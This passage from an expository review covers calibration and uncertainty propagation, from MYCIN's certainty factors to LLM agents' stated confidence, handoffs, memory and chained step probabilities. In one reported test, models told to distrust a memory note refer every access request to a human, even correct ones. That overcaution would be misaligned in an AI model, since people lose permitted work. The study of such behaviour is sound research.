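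*The empirical accuracy of uncertain inference models* reports a similar pattern on problems with known answers. Some well-known methods did only about as well as linear regression, and often much worse than a simple probability model that assumed independence. The paper recommends caution with some commercial expert-system software.

Full probability models have a weakness too, since they can give confident wrong answers when their inputs are wrong. In *Robust Inference Policies*, a study from around 1990, Lehner (2013) simulated 1,000 random problems with one hypothesis and four pieces of evidence, then added errors to the probabilities. He compared a full Bayesian calculation with a simple tally that added a point for each piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5, subtracted a point for each with a ratio below two-thirds, and treated the prior similarly.

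With exact inputs, the Bayesian method had a Brier score of 0.088 and the tally had 0.166 (lower is better). With errors of up to 0.3 in either direction, the Bayesian method was still better, at 0.137 against 0.185. With errors of up to 0.6, it was worse, at 0.264 against 0.239. It was also worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

The tally could be safer even when the inputs had smaller errors. When they could be off by 0.3, its firm conclusions were wrong 13% of the time, compared with 15% for the Bayesian method. But it reached a firm conclusion in only about 40% of cases, against 85%. The Bayesian method was still better at separating true hypotheses from false ones at nearly every level of error. A user with enough past results could therefore correct much of the Bayesian method's overconfidence by adjusting its probabilities to match them, but without such results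 the tally's caution is an advantage.

### Accuracy, theory and algorithms

The order of events suggests that accuracy was not the main reason belief networks replaced certainty factors. Adams published his critique in 1976, and Heckerman's reinterpretation and Pearl's message-passing method followed in the mid-1980s. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published their algorithm in 1988, the year of the first Pathfinder comparison. The tests of belief networks on lymph nodes and on patients with several diseases came later. None of these studies reran MYCIN's cases with a probability model in place of its formulas.

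The accuracy results support the change from certainty factors to probability where many findings bear on several diseases that could occur together. They support it much less where a program only has to pick one disease, since the CF-like method in Pathfinder led to the same losses as simple Bayes. Probability also has a more general, theoretical advantage. The numbers in a network have a definite meaning, so Heckerman and Nathwani could trace a poor diagnosis to a missing dependency or a bad estimate and correct it. The new algorithms weakened the objection that such models were impractical but did not remove it, since a diagnosis could still take three hours.

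MYCIN's builders stopped work on its infectious-disease knowledge in 1978 because they had learned how difficult it was to introduce such a system into clinical practice, not because a more accurate program had displaced it. They had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did.

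## How reliable a language model's stated confidence is

Doctors chose MYCIN's certainty factors in advance and had to defend them to colleagues. An agent's stated confidence comes from the same model that did the work, usually in the same message as the result. Every method of combining uncertainty across steps starts from stated confidence or a substitute for it.

### Ways of asking a model

The most direct way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a number. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer.

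The meaning of a model's stated confidence depends on when the model gives it. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, averages five estimates of the probability of success, each given when the model has seen only the task instructions. This average is a forecast made before the attempt starts. A number given with a finished answer expresses confidence in that answer. A number given halfway through a run is a forecast that should change as the run goes well or badly.

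A model can also hedge in words, but then the reader needs a scale to interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale based on studies of how people interpret such phrases, where "possible" covers 40–55%, "likely" 55–70%, "very likely" 80–90% and "certain" anything above 90%. Individual readers may not share this scale. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers rated the confidence of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings fell within one standard deviation of the most reliable workers' average for that level of confidence, though careless raters probably account for some of the scatter.

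Another approach, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. The probability of the token "True" is taken as the model's confidence in its answer. This method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial providers hide.

### Other signals of doubt

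Token probabilities can also be used directly as a confidence signal. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, which falls with length, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Taking the geometric mean instead removes the effect of length and gives 0.95. Both results measure how predictable the wording was. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which split the probability although they are the same answer.

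A second signal is agreement among repeated samples. If a model gives the same answer in seven attempts out of ten, its confidence is 70%. This detects inconsistent answers but not a mistake the model makes every time. It also takes a lot of computation, since five samples at each of 30 steps require 150 generations. Lin and colleagues add that repeating a whole run may be impossible if the run sends a message or deletes a file, because the repetition changes the environment.

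Developers with access to a model's internal states can train a small classifier on them, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right. Running a probe at each step takes very little compute, but users of a closed model cannot build one.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared token probabilities, agreement among resampled runs, and self-assessment on complete runs of tool-using agents, with five models and four sets of tasks. Agreement was often the best predictor of success, but it took three extra runs per task. Among the methods that needed little extra compute, asking the model to judge its own run was best in most settings. Token probabilities were erratic, and no method was reliable for every model and task. Stated confidence is therefore a reasonable default when resampling takes too much compute, provided someone has checked it on the same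 model and task.

### What current models state

In early 2025 the usual problem was extreme overconfidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard questions, reports that the first models it measured got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80%. It uses a version of the ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. By autumn 2026 the top entry was right 54.8% of the time, with an error of 39%. The next two were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. The benchmark is harsh by design, because question writers could submit only questions that had stumped several leading models of the time.

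Some of the newest models err in the other direction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, had agents answer questions about changes in land from four decades of satellite data and state a confidence with each answer:

| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Right among those | Answers below 70% | Right among those | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% | 0.79 |
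| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 77.6% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 96.4% | 11.2% | 72.0% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.67 |

A system that accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would reject nearly every answer from Opus 5.5 and accept nearly every answer from Gemini 3 Flash, including most of its mistakes. The two Claude models are underconfident, but their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so a user with past results could correct it. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence would be harder to correct. Its mean was 94% on questions the model could compute from the data and 91% on questions that required mapping from images, while its accuracy fell from 92% to 66%.

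The same developers' models differ in a similar way on an unrelated task, naming the author of a text. In tests reported in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 14.9%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 16.7% of the time with a mean of 23.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with a mean of 43%, so no single discount on stated confidence would suit all three models.

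Stated confidence also reveals little about faults outside the model. Zhang and colleagues altered the values from one satellite so that land appeared to change when it had not. In the runs where this made a correct result wrong, mean confidence fell only from 86% to 79%.

Forecasts made before an attempt can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Of these, 87 were clear and still open. The model's forecasts for them averaged 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, since the model resolved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other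 70.

The selection causes some of this overconfidence. A list of problems that a model rates as promising will contain many that it has overrated, even if its errors are evenly spread over all problems. The same can happen when an agent considers several approaches and takes the one it rates highest.

### Round numbers and changes of wording

Stated confidences cluster around a few values, as MYCIN's certainty factors did around 0.8 and 0.2. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. The confidences were as concentrated at high values for wrong answers as for right ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, nearly all the confidences from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25%, the chance of guessing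 right among four options, or between 80% and 100%. Its Brier score was 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 it would score by guessing at random and stating 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access.

A model that bunches its stated confidence around one value can look well calibrated if its accuracy happens to be close to that value. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models the same chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84%.

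The wording of the request matters too. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini short factual questions and converted its hedges into numbers with a program trained on people's ratings:

| How GPT-5 mini expressed confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual wording | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Wording after a request to hedge when unsure | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
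| A number | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

Adding one instruction to the prompt cut the calibration error on SimpleQA by almost a third. On NQ-Open, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than confidence stated as a number, but the number was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A calibration result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and editing an agent's prompt can invalidate it.

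### Training for calibration

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can worsen calibration, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. Developers can add calibration to the reward. One common version is:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question. Stating 60% lowers its reward by 0.24 on average, and stating 95% lowers it by 0.36, so the model earns more by stating the accurate number.

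When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence by only 9.7%. They attribute this to the bunching of its stated confidence around a few values. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on the outputs it produces, and they prove that the training signal for changing any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. A model that writes "95%" in 99 answers out of 100 therefore gets almost no feedback on the reward for writing "40%". Training then shifts its answers among the few values it already uses often until its average confidence is right.

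CalibSFT, a proposed remedy, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score of 0 or 1. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target. From wrong answers, the model learns the confidence but not the reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, CalibSFT reduced calibration error and made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

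Eikema and colleagues instead train a model to choose hedges that match how much its repeated answers agree. They score this match from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to the agreement. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after the better version of it. One model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The trained model doesn't need resampling, but if it always gives the same wrong answer, it learns to express certainty in that answer, because its answers agree.

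### Forecasts during a run

An agent's user would like to know during the run whether it is likely to succeed. To test whether agents can tell them, Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for their confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. The first task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions in at most six steps each.

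The trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) measures how well calibrated an agent's forecasts of success are during a run. Each step at which the agent gives a forecast is a checkpoint, and each checkpoint is labelled with the final outcome of its run. An agent that forecasts 50%, 70% and 90% and then fails contributes three forecasts that should have been low. The TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE computed over the checkpoints from all runs.

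Because this measure doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, Lin and colleagues also report a signed gap for each part of the run, the average forecast minus the success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence. They ran the same questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then tested two smaller models on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents have up to 50 steps to finish a chore:

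| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | TC-ECE | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident late in the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than the 32B model but worse calibrated, although its late-run figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The long runs come from small models, so the size of the drift in frontier agents on long tasks is still unknown.

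The 32B model's figures suggest that the drift arises because the agent barely lowers its forecast once the easy questions are finished and the runs still going are mostly in trouble. At the first step its average forecast was about 49%, and 66% of the runs went on to succeed. At the sixth step the average forecast was about 45%, but only two of the 15 remaining runs succeeded. On ALFWorld, Llama's forecasts rose as its prospects got worse, from roughly 60% early on to more than 83% in the last ten steps.

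### Why one correction for all steps fails

Correcting an agent's forecasts by replacing them with their past success rates can leave forecasts made late in a run far too high. Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success at 80 early checkpoints and 20 late ones. Of these, 68 early checkpoints and 8 late ones belong to runs that succeed. That is 76 out of 100, so the correction changes 80% to 76%. The corrected forecast is perfectly calibrated over all checkpoints, but the success rate is 85% for early checkpoints and 40% for late ones, so late forecasts are still 36 points too high.

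Lin and colleagues found this pattern in the 32B model's runs. A single correction for all steps reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but it left the gaps at late checkpoints almost unchanged. Late checkpoints are few, so they have little influence on the correction or the overall score. Correcting each step separately would solve this in principle, but 15 runs are too few to estimate a correction for the sixth step.

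### When a step counter forecasts better

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents with a forecaster that sees only the current step number. They fitted it to the outcomes of other runs on the same task. On ALFWorld it beat both agents, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama. Llama's score is below 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident at checkpoints in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

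The counter ranks runs well when successful runs finish early and failing ones reach the step limit. The easiest type of ALFWorld chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. On HotpotQA, two-thirds of the 32B model's runs took exactly three steps, so the number of steps gave little information about success. The counter's AUROC was 0.56, against 0.59 for the agent's forecasts, a difference too small to be conclusive. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counter was no better than chance, and the agent's forecasts ranked the runs clearly better.

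The counter had an advantage in calibration because it was fitted to past outcomes and the agents' forecasts were not. Fitting the forecasts to past outcomes too fixed their calibration but not their ranking. For Llama, the corrected forecast was about 11% at every checkpoint, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which run to stop. A fair counter must also use only the steps taken so far. Adding the run's final length raised its AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.56 to 0.65, but that length is unknown while the agent is still working.

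Confidence in single actions was no better as a warning. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first action in each run that made the remaining plan longer. This first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step, average confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. Llama's figure was close to its usual confidence, which was 11 to 13 points below the share of its actions that were correct by this measure, about 96%. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got the remaining plan back to its earlier length, but no more than 10% of all runs with an error succeeded, because recovering had used up too many steps.

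## What is lost when one step hands its result to the next

A well-calibrated confidence helps the next step only if the agent passes it on. Suppose the research agent that looked up a city's water use has to choose what to search for: all the water supplied (including leaks), the water billed to all customers, or the water billed to households. In one run the model gives these options weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The agent sends the same query and gets the same results in both runs, so the later steps have no record that the choice in the second run was nearly a tie.

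The weights come from an example by Shi, Zhang and colleagues in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026). They point out that a search engine needs one query and a data field needs one value, so the model must pick one option and drop the rest. They use "confidence laundering" to mean that an uncertain choice then looks like a finished product, such as a valid query or a fluent answer, and the next step relies on it too much. In another of their examples, someone asks where the composer of *The Dark Knight* soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but an agent might pass on only that Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany. A later step that checks Zimmer's birthplace will find no error.

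MYCIN could have kept the near tie, because it stored a certainty factor with each competing value, and any rule that used a value also used its certainty factor. A doubtful fact therefore could not become certain just by passing to the next rule.

The receiver can also estimate the uncertainty itself, but this can't fully replace passing it on. Shi and colleagues note that a receiver that sees only the query must make the same estimate whether that query was a clear choice or a near tie. Search results may help, since a page of irrelevant links suggests a bad query. But in the water example, all three searches could return genuine totals, which wouldn't reveal the near tie. Lin and colleagues add that an early error is almost impossible to locate from the final output alone.

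### How much doubt a receiver can recover

Shi and colleagues tested several kinds of handoff with Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions. The model wrote a web query, read the results and answered. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and labelled the question uncertain if the answers were widely scattered. A second component then had to pick out the uncertain questions from what it received:

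| What the handoff contained | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| The answer and a signal from the model's internal states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

They also trained probes on the model's internal states at three depths. Even a linear probe could detect uncertainty, and probes on later layers gave better results. The share of questions that counted as uncertain varied little with HotpotQA's difficulty ratings, at 78% for easy questions, 82% for medium ones and 77% for hard ones. A receiver therefore can't judge the model's uncertainty from a question's difficulty rating.

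The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of all these questions were labelled uncertain. If the test set had a similar share, always answering "uncertain" would beat the first two handoffs and match the third. The labels also measure disagreement among the model's answers, so they miss mistakes the model makes consistently and favour a signal taken from the same model.

Recovering uncertainty is useful only if the next step acts on it. Shi and colleagues compared several language models with and without an uncertainty signal from the previous step, and every model was less overconfident with the signal.

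### What a probability leaves out

Even an accurate probability can be useless to the receiver. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. The receiver can't tell from these two probabilities whether the connectors match, but could if the agents passed on the types instead.

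Chu and Shen measured what such reports lose using logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, with the two reports and zero with the two facts. In a longer version of the task, the product's capacity and temperature range also had to fit the order. Pooled probabilities gave the right prediction in 44 of 60 cases for each of the three models tested, while a model that received the specifications was right in all 60. Two of the three had reported exact probabilities, so their errors came from the message format.

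Probabilities were enough in a different task, where three agents each read a separate sensor and the readings were conditionally independent given the machine's state. Pooling the reported probabilities, with a correction for an inspection result that all three agents had seen, gave the exact posterior. MYCIN needed the same kind of independence for parallel combination.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, a later paper from the same group, tested whether richer handoffs help a receiver correct mistakes. Qwen3-8B first answered questions from evidence that only it could see. The receiver got a handoff from this first step, followed by new public evidence, and could revise the answer. The table gives the number of correct answers:

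| Benchmark and number of questions | Before revision | Alternatives with weights | 128-token summary of the private evidence | Alternatives, weights and internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA, 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics, 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA, 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Across all four benchmarks, the short summary produced about five-sixths of the improvement that the internal states did, while the weights produced less than two-fifths. So a developer without access to internal states can get most of the benefit by passing on the evidence in ordinary text.

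Keeping the alternatives can still help. For one statistics question, the first step gave 92% to a wrong option and 5% to the right one. A worked derivation raised the right option to 77%, and a check of the derivation raised it to 87%. However, the method can't add answers to the list, so an omitted answer can gain support only as part of an "other" category.

Sending all the evidence doesn't guarantee that the receiver will use it correctly. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, and it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it had eight times as much room for reasoning, and also when the agent with the question first said which entry it needed, which used a quarter of the message allowance. But a smaller model, Gemma, omitted its question in 32 of 50 such exchanges.

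### How rewriting removes hedges

Confidence stated in words can also change when a model rewrites the message. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. When the models simply paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one radiology example, the rewrite presented a lung disease as the explanation for a finding, when the original had called it only a possible explanation.

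These judgements are subjective, and the 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another. GPT-5.4 mini matched their average judgement better than a typical individual did, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single judgement.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, still changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for Haiku 4.5. The two models' results on radiology were almost the same.

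Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, but that hardly helps a receiver that gets only one of the messages.

Summaries can remove some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost many conversational hedges and gained a smaller number of formal ones. A summary may therefore sound cautious but still omit the speaker's hesitation.

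### What memory keeps

When an agent stores a memory, it hands information to a later run, perhaps weeks afterwards. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. In the test conversations, someone mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. She later lost those rights. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products updated the fact, and an agent deciding access requests wrongly granted none of 16. When the correction came outside that conversation, both products stored Alice's promotion as a fact, stated without qualification. The agent then wrongly granted 11 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

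*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a further danger, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and its actions produce observations that seem to confirm it. The paper attributes this to the common practice of storing one definite conclusion per memory entry, and proposes storing probabilities. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) also records the origin of each assertion and the evidence for it. Both designs restore something like the number that MYCIN stored with each fact.

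The format of a hedge affects whether it survives. In earlier work, Kwon found that 55% of memory entries based on conversational hearsay lost the signs that the claim was uncertain or second-hand, compared with 7% of those based on business email. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields for source, certainty and date. A model had to compress each claim, along with several other notes, into very few words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of cases with labelled fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed text longer did not help.

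Labelled fields are therefore an easy improvement, but even with them, Haiku lost the doubt or the whole claim more than two-thirds of the time under this much pressure. Fields also worked less well when sources disagreed. On the seven such claims, Sonnet did no better with fields than with brackets, perhaps because a single source field can't easily hold two conflicting attributions.

### Whether receivers respond to doubt

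A hedge that survives the handoff may still have no effect. Kwon gave five models a false note about Alice's rights and varied only the wording. When the note was a flat statement, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing the statement to a user made almost no difference to four of them. When the note said "probably", the two Claude models granted no requests and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement.

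Adding a warning to the note gave mixed results. In another version of the test, an "unverified" label cut wrong decisions from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B, both models from 2024. An instruction not to trust the note stopped wrong decisions in all five models, but only because they referred every request to a human, even when the note was correct.

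Three of the models decided every request correctly when they could also look Alice up in a staff directory. The directory was always right in this test, whereas real records sometimes contain errors. Still, a warning is much more useful when the receiver has some way to check.

### What a message between steps should contain

Each way of passing doubt on allows the next step to do something different:

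| What the message adds | What the next step can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Decide whether to check the result | Gives no hint of what to check |
| A reason in words | Decide what to check | Rewriting can strengthen or remove it |
| Alternatives with weights | Switch to another option when new evidence arrives | The list may leave out the right answer |
| The evidence, its source and its date | Judge the claim again and notice if it is out of date | It can be long, and the receiver may misread it |
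| Internal states | Detect doubt that the text doesn't express | People can't read them, and many providers don't expose them |

Internal states are also specific to the model that produced them. Shi and colleagues had to train their receiver for each model, so a different model might need a new one. But their method needs less text. With Qwen3-8B, it used 578 tokens per BoolQ question, compared with 4,733 for a method that stores written explanations and has the model reflect on them.

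For most agents, a short message with labelled fields seems best. The water agent could pass on the total it found, the report's title and year, its confidence, and a note that it narrowly chose "water supplied" over "water billed to households". The next step could then look up the household figure or ask the user which one they meant. A single field called "water use" would hide that choice, even if it came with a high confidence score.

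*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN's builders faced the same problem with words. One of the program's questions was whether an earlier drug dose had been "adequate", and its rules relied on the doctor and the rule's author meaning the same thing by this. MYCIN's builders let rule writers add an explanation, which appeared if the doctor typed a question mark. An agent that receives an unclear result could likewise request an explanation from the step that produced it, if that step's evidence is still available.

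## Multiplying confidences along a chain of steps

Even if every step passes its confidence on intact, someone still has to turn the numbers into a probability that the run succeeded. The simplest method is the product rule, which multiplies them. Twenty steps with a stated confidence of 0.95 each give the run a 36% chance of success:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If each step actually succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.90²⁰, or 12%. Overestimating each step's success rate by five percentage points, which a user would hardly notice at any single step, triples the estimate for the run.

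MYCIN's serial formula used the same arithmetic, so a chain of twenty rules with certainty factors (CFs) of 0.95, starting from a certain fact, would also end at 0.36. A CF of 0.36 still indicates support for the conclusion, whereas a 0.36 probability of success means the run will probably fail.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out what one must assume to describe a whole task by a single step accuracy, p. Every step must have that accuracy regardless of what happened at the others, and the model must never correct a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then:

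number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, the formula gives about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.90, 14 at 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because the formula implies that an already accurate model needs only a small improvement to complete much longer tasks.

### Calibrated steps and a miscalibrated product

An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated at every step while the product of those confidences is a badly wrong estimate of the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. The right confidence for each step is 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed only on heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds.

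For two steps with average success rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact formula is:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 1 in the first coin example and −1 in the second, so the last term adds 0.25 in the first and subtracts 0.25 in the second. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and have a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.027, or about 84%. With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that all the steps succeed, although the individual success rates alone still set its upper and lower limits.

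Multiplication is exact if each factor is a survival factor, the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Writing q for the survival factors and R for the probability that every step succeeds:

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. Suppose the agent that looked up a city's water use finds the right document in 90% of runs. It reads the total correctly 99% of the time when it has the right document and 60% of the time when it has the wrong one, or about 95% overall. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89, while multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.86.

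Survival factors are hard to measure because only runs without an earlier failure provide data on them. If every survival factor is 0.90, only about 135 of 1,000 test runs reach the twentieth step without an error. Lin and colleagues suggest that, with enough labelled runs, it may be better to fit a forecast directly to the final outcomes.

A stated confidence may also be a forecast that the whole run will succeed, rather than a survival factor. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that "this step is correct" has no clear meaning when many different paths lead to success, and that the confidence at each step should predict the run's eventual success. Multiplying such forecasts would be a mistake. Five successive forecasts of 80% multiply to 33%, but the agent's estimate after the fifth step is still 80%.

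Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asks agents to state two numbers at each step: their confidence that the action brings the task closer to completion, given their current understanding of the request, and how incompletely the user specified the request. Keeping these numbers separate also helps when multiplying confidences across steps. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of having understood the request. If it has, each of five steps succeeds 98% of the time, and if it hasn't, they all fail. The probability that the run succeeds is 0.80 × 0.98⁵, or 72%. An agent that includes its doubt about the request in every step would state 0.784 five times, which counts the same doubt five times and gives a product of 30%. If the agent leaves that doubt out, the product is 90%.

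Lin and colleagues also consider a definition under which a step counts as successful only if the run can still succeed after it. Under that definition, a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. In the second coin example, the first step would count as a failure even on heads, because the second step is then bound to fail. But when a step happens, nobody can observe whether the run can still succeed, and estimating that is as hard as forecasting the whole run.

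### Overconfidence and dependence

Success rates averaged over all runs are easier to measure than survival factors, so Lin and colleagues worked out how far the product of these average rates can be from the truth. Start with the average rates, p, and replace them with the survival factors, q, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the product by no more than the difference between q and p at that step, because all the other factors lie between 0 and 1. The first step has no earlier steps, so its two rates are equal. This gives:

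|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_T − p_T|

The difference at step k depends on the correlation, ρ_k, between success at that step and success at all the earlier ones:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

Here R_{k−1} is the probability that all the earlier steps succeeded. The last square root is 1 when half the runs are still free of errors and 3 when only a tenth are, so the same correlation has a larger effect late in a run. The bound therefore becomes useless for long runs. With twenty steps and survival factors of 0.90, a correlation of about 0.13 at every step pushes the bound above 1, which is the most that two probabilities can differ.

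In practice people multiply stated confidences, which brings in a second error. Lin and colleagues separate the two by using the product of the average rates as a midpoint:

stated product − R = (stated product − average-rate product) − (R − average-rate product)

The first bracket is positive if the agent is overconfident at its steps. The second, which is subtracted, is positive if steps tend to succeed together. Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.95 at each of the twenty steps but has an average success rate of 0.90, and dependence between the steps raises the run's true chance of success from 12% to 25%. The stated product of 36% is then 11 points too high, because overconfidence adds 24 points to the error and dependence subtracts 13. If dependence had raised the true chance to 36%, the stated product would have been right by accident, and correcting the step confidences to 0.90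 would have made the estimate for the run much worse by lowering it to 12%.

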